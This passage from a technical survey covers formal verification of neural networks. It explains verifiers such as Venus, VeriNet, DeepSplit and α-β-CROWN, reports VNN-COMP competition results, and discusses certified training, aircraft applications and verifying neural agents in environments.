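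### Venus and dependencies between units

If the example has a third unit, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, its input ranges from −3 to 1, so it may be on or off. But if $h_1$ is off, $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 0, so the input of $h_3$ is at most −1 and $h_3$ is off too. A verifier can therefore skip the case where $h_1$ is off and $h_3$ is on, which removes two of the eight on-off patterns of the three units.

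Botoeva and colleagues built the verifier Venus around such dependencies, each of which rules out a quarter of all patterns. To find one between two units in the same layer, Venus sets the input of each to zero in turn and bounds the input of the other. Here, $z_1 = 0$ makes the input of $h_3$ equal to −1, and setting the input of $h_3$ to zero makes $z_1 = 1$. A negative bound in the first test and a positive one in the second mean that $h_3$ must be off whenever $h_1$ is off. For units in consecutive layers, Venus calculates how far the later unit's bounds would move if the earlier unit were off. It doesn't need to compare layers further apart, because dependencies between neighbouring layers already rule out every pattern that longer-range ones would.

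Venus passes a dependency to the solver as an extra linear constraint, or cut. For the dependency above, the cut is $\delta_3 \le \delta_1$. Venus looks for dependencies while the solver is running, because each split narrows the bounds on other units and can create new dependencies. Each search takes time, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Venus was fastest when it searched at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 of the points where the solver allowed it.

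The experiments covered an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512. For 100 images each, the property was local robustness, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The third benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. Each query had a limit of one hour, and each benchmark a limit of 24 hours. The table gives the number of queries that each tool solved, with the total time in seconds:

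| Verifier | MNIST (100) | CIFAR-10 (100) | ACAS Xu (172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 (5,953) | 100 (857) | 170 (19,643) |
| NSVerify | 95 (26,907) | 100 (6,899) | 6 (time limit) |
| Neurify | 65 (126,007) | 76 (87,178) | 167 (23,629) |
| Marabou | 0 (time limit) | 0 (time limit) | 156 (140,917) |

Venus solved at least as many queries as any other tool on all three benchmarks. The paper's introduction claims speed-ups of at least an order of magnitude, but the table shows speed-ups that large in only some comparisons. Venus was only 4.5 times faster than NSVerify on MNIST and 1.2 times faster than Neurify on ACAS Xu.

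It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dependencies. The researchers turned dependency analysis off for ACAS Xu, where splitting the five inputs worked better. On the MNIST images that every variant could verify, dependencies alone reduced the average time from 38 seconds with the plain encoding to 26. But Venus solved no more images with them than the 98 it solved with the plain encoding. A different kind of cut, taken from earlier work by Anderson and colleagues, brought the number to 100. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), a later version of Venus also used dependencies to choose which units to split on, and adjusted the relaxation of each ReLU to reduce the error in later layers.

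### VeriNet and the search for counterexamples

When a bound is too loose, a linear-programming solver can return an input at which the relaxed network breaks the property. In the example, it might return $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the triangle relaxation allows $y = 3$. Henriksen and Lomuscio's verifier, VeriNet, runs the real network on this input. The real output is 2, so the counterexample is spurious. VeriNet then uses gradients to change the input in small steps, starting from the same point, to push the output towards a real violation. If the specification had been $y \le 1.5$, the solver's input would have been a real counterexample and VeriNet could have stopped there.

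If the search finds nothing, VeriNet splits on the unit whose error has the most effect on the output bounds. It estimates this effect from the errors stored during symbolic propagation. In the example, both errors are 1, so either unit can come first. Neurify, the closest earlier tool, worked through the layers in a fixed order instead.

VeriNet also supports the sigmoid and tanh functions, whose graphs are smooth S-shaped curves. For these, it chooses the bounding line that minimises the area between the line and the curve. The method is sound for all three functions, but the completeness proof covers only ReLU networks because sigmoid and tanh remain curved after a split.

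Henriksen and Lomuscio first compared VeriNet with Neurify on MNIST networks of 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per case. VeriNet found all the counterexamples in under a second each, while Neurify timed out on several of those cases. Counting each timeout as an hour, Henriksen and Lomuscio calculated a total speed-up of more than 4,000 times on these cases. Nearly all of the speed-up came from the gradient search, since only one case needed branching. On the robust cases that required branching, VeriNet was usually about ten times faster.

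Their largest network, for CIFAR-10, had seven convolutional layers and 56,384 ReLUs, and to their knowledge no complete method had verified a larger one. They tested 50 images at each of several sizes of change:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

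Pixel values in these tests apparently ran from 0 to 255, so a change of 1 would be a single step in brightness. VeriNet could prove robustness only against changes smaller than that. Completeness also guarantees little in practice, because no computer could work through $2^{56{,}384}$ branches.

### DeepSplit and indirect effects

Splitting on a unit removes that unit's own error, which VeriNet takes into account. It also narrows the bounds of units in later layers, so the relaxations of those units become tighter too. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), estimate this indirect effect by scoring each unit $h$ as follows:

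$$s(h) = s_{\text{dir}}(h) + \sum_{h'} \alpha(h, h')\, s(h')$$

The first term is the direct effect on the output bounds. The sum is over all units $h'$ in later hidden layers, and $\alpha(h, h')$ estimates the share of the error at $h'$ that the split would remove. If $h$ passes an error of 0.5 to a unit whose input has an upper bound of 1, that share is 0.5, so $h$ receives half of that unit's score. The verifier computes the scores from the last hidden layer backwards.

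DeepSplit also combines two kinds of symbolic propagation. One works forwards, as in VeriNet. The other starts from a unit or output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs are left, which often gives tighter bounds. At each unit, DeepSplit uses whichever bound is tighter.

All tools ran on the same computer, with a limit of 30 minutes per case, on seven image networks from a 2020 verification competition. On the fully connected networks, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet and had 21% fewer timeouts than nnenum, the tool with the next fewest. On the convolutional networks, DeepSplit was 7.4 times faster than nnenum, but ERAN, a slower tool from another group, proved 251 cases safe compared with DeepSplit's 240. The speed-ups compare each tool's fastest cases, which may differ between tools.

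A further experiment, on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, measured what each part of the method contributed. The full method solved 75 cases with an average of 8,643 branches. Without the indirect effect, it solved the same cases but needed 174,040 branches and took about 14 times as long. Without backward propagation, it solved 72 cases and needed almost 1.5 million branches. The better bounds therefore mattered more than the better choice of splits, which gave the paper its name.

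### Semidefinite relaxations

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, and this limits how tight it can be, however well a verifier solves the resulting linear program. Semidefinite relaxations get past the limit by also keeping track of products of variables. They start from another exact description of a ReLU:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0$$

The last equation forces $h$ to be either 0 or $z$. The verifier collects all products of pairs from the list $1, x_1, x_2, h_1, h_2$ in a matrix $P$. Every constraint is then linear in the entries of $P$. The problem is hard because these entries must be products of single numbers. The relaxation requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are dot products of vectors. In effect, each variable may be a vector instead of a number.

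This relaxation is tight enough to prove the example property without any splits. Treating the variables as vectors and adding the equations for the two ReLUs gives

$$|h_1|^2 + |h_2|^2 = x_1 \cdot (h_1 + h_2) + x_2 \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$$

Let $a$ be the length of $h_1 + h_2$ and $b$ the length of $h_1 - h_2$. The left side equals $(a^2 + b^2)/2$. The vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length at most 1, so the right side is at most $a + b$. Therefore $(a - 1)^2 + (b - 1)^2 \le 2$, and $a$ is at most $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. The bound on $y$ cannot exceed $a$, so it is below 2.5.

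For a single ReLU, the standard semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation, even if the unit is stable. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues therefore add the top line of the triangle as an extra constraint, and prove that the combined bound is at least as good as either alone. They also replace the matrix for the whole network with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers, which leaves the bound unchanged as long as the matrices agree where they overlap. They report that their method is ten times faster than the original semidefinite method and verifies more images than the best linear relaxations on some networks.

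In 2022, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio tightened the relaxation again in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* by multiplying existing constraints together. For example, if $h \le 2$ and $x \ge -1$, then $(h - 2)(x + 1) \le 0$, which is another linear constraint on $P$. By their count, two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units would produce about five million such constraints. Their algorithm adds only some, starting with those for the largest weights. They report that the share of cases certified as robust on MNIST networks rose from 35% to 70% with about 1,000 units and from 0% to 82% with about 10,000.

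According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the computation needed to solve a semidefinite program grows with the cube of its size, which restricts these verifiers to small models. The paper's method uses semidefinite programming to derive a better linear bound for an ordinary bound-propagation verifier, and needs only one extra parameter per layer.

### Current verifiers and the choice of splits

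The Imperial tools call a solver on the CPU, either for the whole problem (Venus) or in each branch (VeriNet and DeepSplit). Verifiers such as α-β-CROWN instead rely on symbolic propagation similar to DeepSplit's backward substitution. This is mostly matrix arithmetic, so a GPU can bound many branches at once. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search rather than from a mixed-integer solver, noting that such solvers scale too badly for their cuts to help with large networks.

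Choosing which unit to split on is as important as it was for DeepSplit. Swisa and Katz (2025) point out in *Learning to Split* that a bad order can create exponentially many subproblems, and they propose training the choice by reinforcement learning. The standard rule in α-β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, shortlists units, simulates a split on each and picks the best.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two levels of splits instead of one. Because this takes a lot of computation, they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice does the most harm. In Marabou, a CPU verifier, they give a simulated split a score of $ab/(a + b + 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of other units it stabilises in each branch. Stabilising nine units in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while stabilising five in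 each scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a verifier has to finish both branches.

The simulations can also show that a unit is on in both branches of a split. It must then be on everywhere, so the verifier never needs to split on it. Venus uses weaker relationships, such as the one between $h_1$ and $h_3$, which hold in only one branch. Davis and colleagues suggest that their own method could be extended to use dependencies between units, so the idea behind Venus may still be useful in newer verifiers.

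Lookahead helped most in Marabou on a benchmark of 235 problems, where it raised the number solved from 30 to 47 with one of the two existing rules. On four MNIST networks, it made little difference, and in two of the eight comparisons it solved slightly fewer cases. In α-β-CROWN, it solved only two more cases across six image networks, though it was faster on average on all six. On a CIFAR-100 network, for instance, α-β-CROWN solved 112 of 200 cases within the limit of six minutes each, both with and without lookahead, but lookahead cut the average time on solved cases from 19.5 to 16.5 seconds. α-β-CROWN could not use the trick of fixing units that are on in both branches. It adapts its relaxation to the current bounds, so narrower bounds on one unit can lead to wider bounds on another, which would make the trick unsound.

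*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes that the spurious counterexamples VeriNet tests should also guide splitting. The verifier would split on the unit whose relaxation is furthest from the real ReLU at the counterexample. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ in the running example, the relaxed and real values of $h_1$ are both 2, but the relaxation allows $h_2 = 1$ when its real value is 0, so the verifier would split on $h_2$. VeriNet's score rates the two units equally because it doesn't consider where the violation occurred.

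### Proofs about real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

All these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ comes out as 0 instead of 1, because the format has too few digits to store $10^8 + 1$. A deployed network can therefore give a different output from the mathematical function the verifier analysed. The verifier rounds its calculations too, so a bound it reports as just below the limit may really be just above it.

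Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledge that VeriNet, Neurify and Marabou are not sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, whereas the incomplete verifier DeepPoly is. In 2020, they knew of no case where this had caused a problem in robustness verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* appeared the following year. Rounding can also prevent a complete verifier from reaching an answer. VeriNet reports "underflow" if it has split on every unit and still can't decide because of numerical precision.

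The risk is greatest when the margin is small. In the running example, the true maximum is 0.5 below the limit, far more than rounding could account for in such a small network. In a deep network, rounding errors can build up over many layers, and the margin may be tiny. One safeguard is to round every bound outwards, so that errors can only make the verifier more conservative. Another is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make such proofs smaller. A checker with exact arithmetic can catch the verifier's rounding errors, but the deployed network still rounds, so the proof also needs a margin large enough to cover the network's own errors.

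## How far network proofs have scaled and where they have been used

Developers who test their own verifier choose the networks, the competing tools and the time limits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, allows a more independent comparison. Its results are also the best available record of how large a network researchers can verify.

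### How the competition works

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the latest edition. A benchmark is a collection of queries, each with a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, and the competing teams vote on which ones count towards the main track. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost.

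A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On 1,080 queries about small text classifiers, for example, the tool nnenum answered 841 correctly, but 54 wrong answers cut its total from 8,410 points to 310. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the first must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Rounding errors complicate this check. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat it as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

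A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. To catch such proofs, one benchmark uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and another turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness argument. Even the overall winner received one penalty, on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

That winner was α-β-CROWN, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. α-β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

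Imperial's VeriNet came second in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and third in 2022, behind α-β-CROWN both times. No Imperial tool entered in 2025 or 2026. Elena Botoeva, first author of the Venus paper, is now at the University of Kent. She and Max Peeperkorn are developing Bright there, which came seventh in 2026.

### The size of the verified networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table gives α-β-CROWN's results on it and on four other benchmarks:

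| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

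The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers were much harder than VGG16, although they are more than 1,800 times smaller. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero, so a verifier can make quick progress by splitting the input ranges.

The results also depend on which queries were selected. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 queries, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a quick method could already verify. The percentages therefore measure performance on selected problems, and a tool might verify a higher or lower share of all images.

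### Training networks for verification

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For inputs between −1 and 1, both of these return $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) - 1, \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x + 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 3)$$

Interval bounds on $f$ give the exact range, from −1 to 1. For $g$, the first unit lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 1 and 5, so the output bounds are −5 and 5. The bounds on $g$ are loose because its two large terms nearly cancel.

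Certified training makes a network easier to verify. At each step, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes to an image, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case that these bounds allow. A verifier can then prove more of the network's properties from quick bounds alone, so it needs less branching. However, this training also rules out weights that would make the network more accurate but its bounds looser.

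Lomuscio and five co-authors published one such method, MTL-IBP, in 2024. It minimises a weighted average of two losses:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The first is the loss on an altered image found by an attack, which may miss the worst case. The second comes from interval bounds and usually overstates the worst-case loss. A larger $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but tends to make it less accurate on unaltered images.

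Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition and ran α-β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Dataset and network | Largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
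|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but protecting a network against changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale, lowers that by more than 30 percentage points. Few users would accept that loss in an image classifier. At 2/255 the loss is smaller, but verification timeouts leave the networks' robustness uncertain. Depending on how the timeouts would have turned out, the wider network could be robust on 60.3% to 74.6% of the images and the narrower one on 66.0% to 72.6%, so nobody can yet tell which is more robust.

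### Beyond pixel noise

Local robustness checks usually allow each pixel to change independently by a small amount. When a camera tilts, the pixels change together, and a pixel at the edge of an object may go from black to white. Allowing independent changes large enough to cover a slight rotation would also allow images that no one could recognise.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove that a network gives a particular image the same label for every rotation angle, or every amount of scaling, shearing or translation, in a stated range. Each pixel's brightness follows a curve as the angle changes, and the verifier needs linear bounds above and below that curve.

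Suppose a pixel is dark in the original image and brightens equally whichever way the image turns. Its brightness is $|t|$, where $t$ runs from −1 (full turn left) to 1 (full turn right). Constant limits allow any brightness from 0 to 1 at every angle. Using a single sloping line as the lower limit is no better overall, because it tightens the limit on one side and loosens it equally on the other. Batten and colleagues use several lines and take the highest at each angle. The lines $t$ and $-t$ together match the curve exactly, which halves the area the verifier has to consider compared with constant limits.

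To find the lines, their program samples some angles and fits lines that stay below the sampled brightness values. The curve might still dip below a line between two samples, so the program uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change to bound the largest possible dip. It then lowers the line by that amount, which makes the method sound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

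Bayesian neural networks pose a different problem. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights $w$ instead of fixed values, which allows it to express uncertainty. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that randomly drawn weights give a robust network:

$$\Pr_w\big[f_w(x') \text{ is safe for every permitted } x'\big]$$

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates this probability by sampling. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) instead computes guaranteed bounds on it by searching for ranges of weights that are all safe.

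For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The output must exceed 0.5 for all inputs from 0.9 to 1.1. A verifier can show that every weight from 0.8 to 1.2 is safe, so the network meets this requirement with a probability of at least 68%. Expanding the range to 0.6–1.4 raises the guarantee to 95%, close to the true value of about 99%. Real networks have far too many weights to search this way, so one of the paper's two algorithms uses gradients to guide the expansion. The bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter than earlier ones.

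For object detectors and vision transformers, the clearest figures come from the competition rather than from Imperial. The detector was a version of YOLOv2, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects. Most of its layers had been replaced by a much smaller network, and its input was only 52 × 52 pixels. α-β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box would still identify the object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image.

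The two vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. α-β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the 200 queries, for changes of up to 1/255. The results of another tool, ACT, listed all 200 as proved. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and this benchmark could hardly expose a false proof. Its proposers had removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample.

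*LipShiFT* (2025) also finds that research on verifying vision transformers lags behind work on convolutional networks. It proposes changing the architecture instead of the verifier. The redesigned transformer has a known limit on how fast its outputs can change with its inputs, so a large enough gap between its top two scores is itself a proof of robustness.

### Assured Autonomy and aircraft

Much of Imperial's work on verifiers came from the DARPA Assured Autonomy project, which aimed to assure the safety of physical systems that depend on machine learning, such as aircraft and vehicles. Imperial lists twelve papers from its part of the project. Most are about methods, but in 2021 Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues published *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*.

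Lomuscio has also worked with Boeing's research division. In the abstract of his IEEE AESS talk, *Towards the assurance of AI-based systems via formal verification*, he lists three applications: estimating an aircraft's distance from the centreline, detecting objects, and detecting runways. A specification for the first could require that no permitted change in lighting moves the estimate by more than half a metre. The abstract gives no success rates, so it indicates which tasks the partners chose to verify but not how reliable the networks were.

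A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, better shows how a certification authority could use a proof. Its three networks predict the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some properties concern small changes around recorded readings. Others require the prediction to lie in a certain range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. In 2026, seven tools each settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

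An authority could check an if-then proof directly against a written requirement, because the proof covers the whole range of readings, not only those near a recorded one. The authority could treat each counterexample as a defect to fix or a reason to restrict when the system may operate. Camera images are harder to verify this way because nobody can write down numerical ranges that contain all images of runways and nothing else. Engineers instead have to select images and verify the neighbourhood of each. The authority would then need separate evidence that the selected images and permitted changes represent real flights. A list of such proofs does not give a failure rate per flight hour, the kind of figure aviation regulators are used to.

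### Safe Intelligence

Lomuscio still leads Safe Intelligence, which sells tools for this kind of checking. Amadeus Capital, one of the company's investors, has a page titled *Safe Intelligence* that describes software for validating machine learning models before deployment and making them more robust. The company offers it for finance, aviation, mobility and robotics. Amadeus names no customers and gives no measured results, so its claim that the technology works at scale has not been publicly proven.

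The company still has close ties to academic research. Lomuscio and Kouvaros both listed it as an affiliation on the 2024 paper about geometric changes, and it and the software company MathWorks paid the computing costs of VNN-COMP 2026.

### What a local certificate leaves out

A local certificate covers only specified changes to chosen inputs. For example, a runway detector might be certified on a thousand photographs under every permitted change in lighting, but those certificates would not apply to a landing in fog if the specification did not include it. Batten and colleagues similarly consider robustness to small pixel changes "inadequate to guarantee safe deployment" of self-driving cars.

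The changes that verifiers can handle may also be physically very small. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark about indoor robots, α-β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries about camera movement. The benchmark's example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves through vibration alone.

Most certificates also cover only a single decision. A controller's output affects what its sensors record next, so small errors can accumulate. Sasaki and colleagues, who ran a separate 2026 competition for networks that control physical systems, note that VNN-COMP does not focus on this feedback.

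Lomuscio accepts that assuring performance in the conditions a system will meet is a major challenge. Part of his answer in the AESS abstract is to verify meaningful changes, such as a different background or viewing angle, instead of changes to pixels. One way is to put an image generator in front of the network. In a competition benchmark about aircraft taxiing, the generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the camera image for the controller. The verifier can then check whole ranges of positions with only four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce for those ranges, but a real camera may record images the generator cannot produce.

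Another part of the answer is robust training, which aims to make a network stable around unverified inputs. Certified accuracy gives some evidence of this stability. If 66% of 10,000 representative test images have certificates, about 66% of new images from the same source should be certifiable too, give or take about one percentage point. The estimate no longer holds if the source changes, for example from images taken only in clear weather to images that include bad weather.

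The Safe AI Lab also works on monitoring systems in use, which could catch such a change. A monitor might warn the pilot when an image is unlike the verified ones, or run a verifier on each image as it arrives. Complete verification is currently too slow to run on each image during a landing, when an answer is needed within a fraction of a second. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, α-β-CROWN left a fifth of the queries undecided even with 100 seconds per image. Such a monitor would have to rely on quick bounds, which are most likely to succeed on networks trained to make them tight.

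## Verifying neural agents acting in an environment

A controller's outputs affect its next inputs, so small errors can add up. A network that steers slightly too far left on every image may pass any check on a single image and still leave the road after twenty. A proof about such a system has to cover a sequence of decisions and how the environment changes between them.

### Neural agent-environment systems

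Lomuscio's lab models this loop as a neural agent-environment system. A neural agent is one whose perception or choice of action comes from a neural network. In its general form, the model has five parts:

- a set $S$ of environment states, each a list of real numbers such as positions and speeds
- a set $I$ of possible initial states
- an observation function $o$, which gives what the agent sees of a state
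- a network $f$, the agent's policy, which turns the observation into an action
- a transition function $t$, which takes a state and an action and gives the set of states that may come next

From a state $s$, the system can move to any state in $t(s, f(o(s)))$. If this set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of states can follow each initial state.

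The specifications are bounded, meaning they refer to a fixed number of steps. For example, $X^k \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after $k$ steps, and $\varphi\, U^{\le k}\, \psi$ means that $\psi$ holds within $k$ steps and $\varphi$ holds until then.

### How over-approximation accumulates

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must never get closer than 1 metre. Its distance $x$ starts somewhere between 1.5 and 2 metres. A one-unit network sets the speed to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ metres per second, and the robot drives at that speed for half a second before the network runs again:

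$$x' = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

As long as $x$ is at least 1, this simplifies to $x' = 0.5x + 0.5$, so the robot halves its remaining distance to the 1-metre mark at every step and never crosses it. Plain interval arithmetic gives a very different picture:

| Step | Exact range of $x$ | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.125 to 1.25 | 0.625 to 1.75 |
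| 3 | 1.063 to 1.125 | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.031 to 1.063 | −0.125 to 1.75 |

In the first step the robot moves between 0.25 and 0.5 metres. Interval arithmetic subtracts the longest move from the shortest distance to get a lower bound of 1 metre, although the robot makes the longest move only if it starts 2 metres away. The resulting range is too wide, and the second step widens it further. After four steps the bounds no longer rule out a collision with the wall.

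A verifier can reduce the error by splitting the initial range. Splitting it in half narrows the range after two steps from 0.625–1.75 to 0.875–1.5. Symbolic propagation is exact here because the unit is always on. If the unit could also be off, its relaxation would add error that carries over to the next step.

### Exact answers for a fixed number of steps

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues avoid this accumulation. They write $n$ copies of the network and the environment into one mixed-integer linear program and set the state at the end of each copy equal to the state at the start of the next. The solver looks for a complete run that ends in an unwanted state. For a fixed $n$, this problem is NP-complete, as is verifying a network on its own.

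The encoding requires a piecewise linear environment. A cart that stops at the ends of its track qualifies, but a pendulum doesn't, because its motion depends on the sine of its angle. Akintunde and colleagues tested a network that balances a pendulum by applying torque, so they trained additional ReLU networks to approximate the sine and cosine. Their definition allows the approximation error to be measured as an average over sample points, which does not limit the error at any particular point. A proof about the approximation therefore does not strictly apply to the pendulum, and the difference between the two can grow with every step.

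The method is still useful for finding faults. In a one-step check, the solver took about 50 milliseconds to find a state in which the pendulum was falling to the left and the network pushed it slightly further left. The counterexample's angle lies outside the range the paper gives for the check, so one of them is probably a misprint. The mirror-image check on the right found no fault, which suggests that training had left the controller lopsided. Longer checks tested whether the pendulum could still be leaning by more than a small angle after $n$ steps. Each step added 246 binary variables, and the solver's time rose from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight.

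### Agents with memory

The pendulum controller reacts only to the current state. A recurrent network also has a hidden state $h$, which it updates with each observation $x_t$:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

An agent based on a recurrent network can choose its action using everything it has observed so far. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) verify such agents by unrolling the recurrent network into a feed-forward one. For a sequence of known length, a feed-forward network with one layer per observation computes the same output as the recurrent one, so an existing encoding applies. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method could verify recurrent networks or agents based on them.

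The unrolled network has to carry later observations forward to the layers that use them. One version multiplies them by $V$ at the start and carries the results, while the other carries the raw observations and multiplies each when it is needed. In the experiment, again with a pendulum, each observation had two numbers and the hidden state had 16, so the second version carried much less. For eight steps, it needed 4,970 variables instead of 11,130. It was faster in every test of four or more steps, and in one eight-step test it took 0.7 seconds instead of 693.

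The tool also found a clear failure in an agent that could only push left or right with a fixed force. Starting with the pendulum upright and at rest, the agent pushed left three times in a row and tipped it over.

### Environments with several possible outcomes

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), which extends a 2020 conference paper, models environments that can move to any of up to $b$ next states at each step. For example, a pilot may respond to a warning more or less sharply, or a wheel may slip. Because more than one future is possible, the specifications are written in a bounded version of CTL, a branching-time logic. $AX^k \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after $k$ steps on every path, and $EX^k \varphi$ means that it holds after $k$ steps on at least one path.

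Bounded safety, which requires every state on every path to be safe for $k$ steps, is the easier case. One unsafe path refutes it, and the solver can select the environment's choices along that path with a few extra binary variables per step. Verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete. Refuting a claim that some path reaches a goal requires showing that every path misses the goal, and with three outcomes per step, ten steps produce 59,049 paths. For bounded CTL as a whole, Akintunde and colleagues prove that verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and that it is in coNEXPTIME.

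Their tool, VenMAS, can build one program for all paths or a separate program for each. They tried both on a frozen lake of 3 × 3 tiles, numbered row by row. The agent starts on tile 1 and has to reach tile 9 without falling into the holes at tiles 3 and 7. It picks a direction, but may slip and move at right angles to it instead. Using separate programs, VenMAS proved in 111 seconds that the trained network avoids the holes for ten steps. The single program took 58 minutes for eight steps and timed out at nine, because it had to bound the agent's position over all outcomes at once, which made the bounds very loose.

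VenMAS also showed that the network cannot guarantee reaching the goal in any number of steps up to ten. This is because of the environment. Tile 1 is a corner, and whichever direction the agent picks there, the ice may push it against an edge and leave it where it is.

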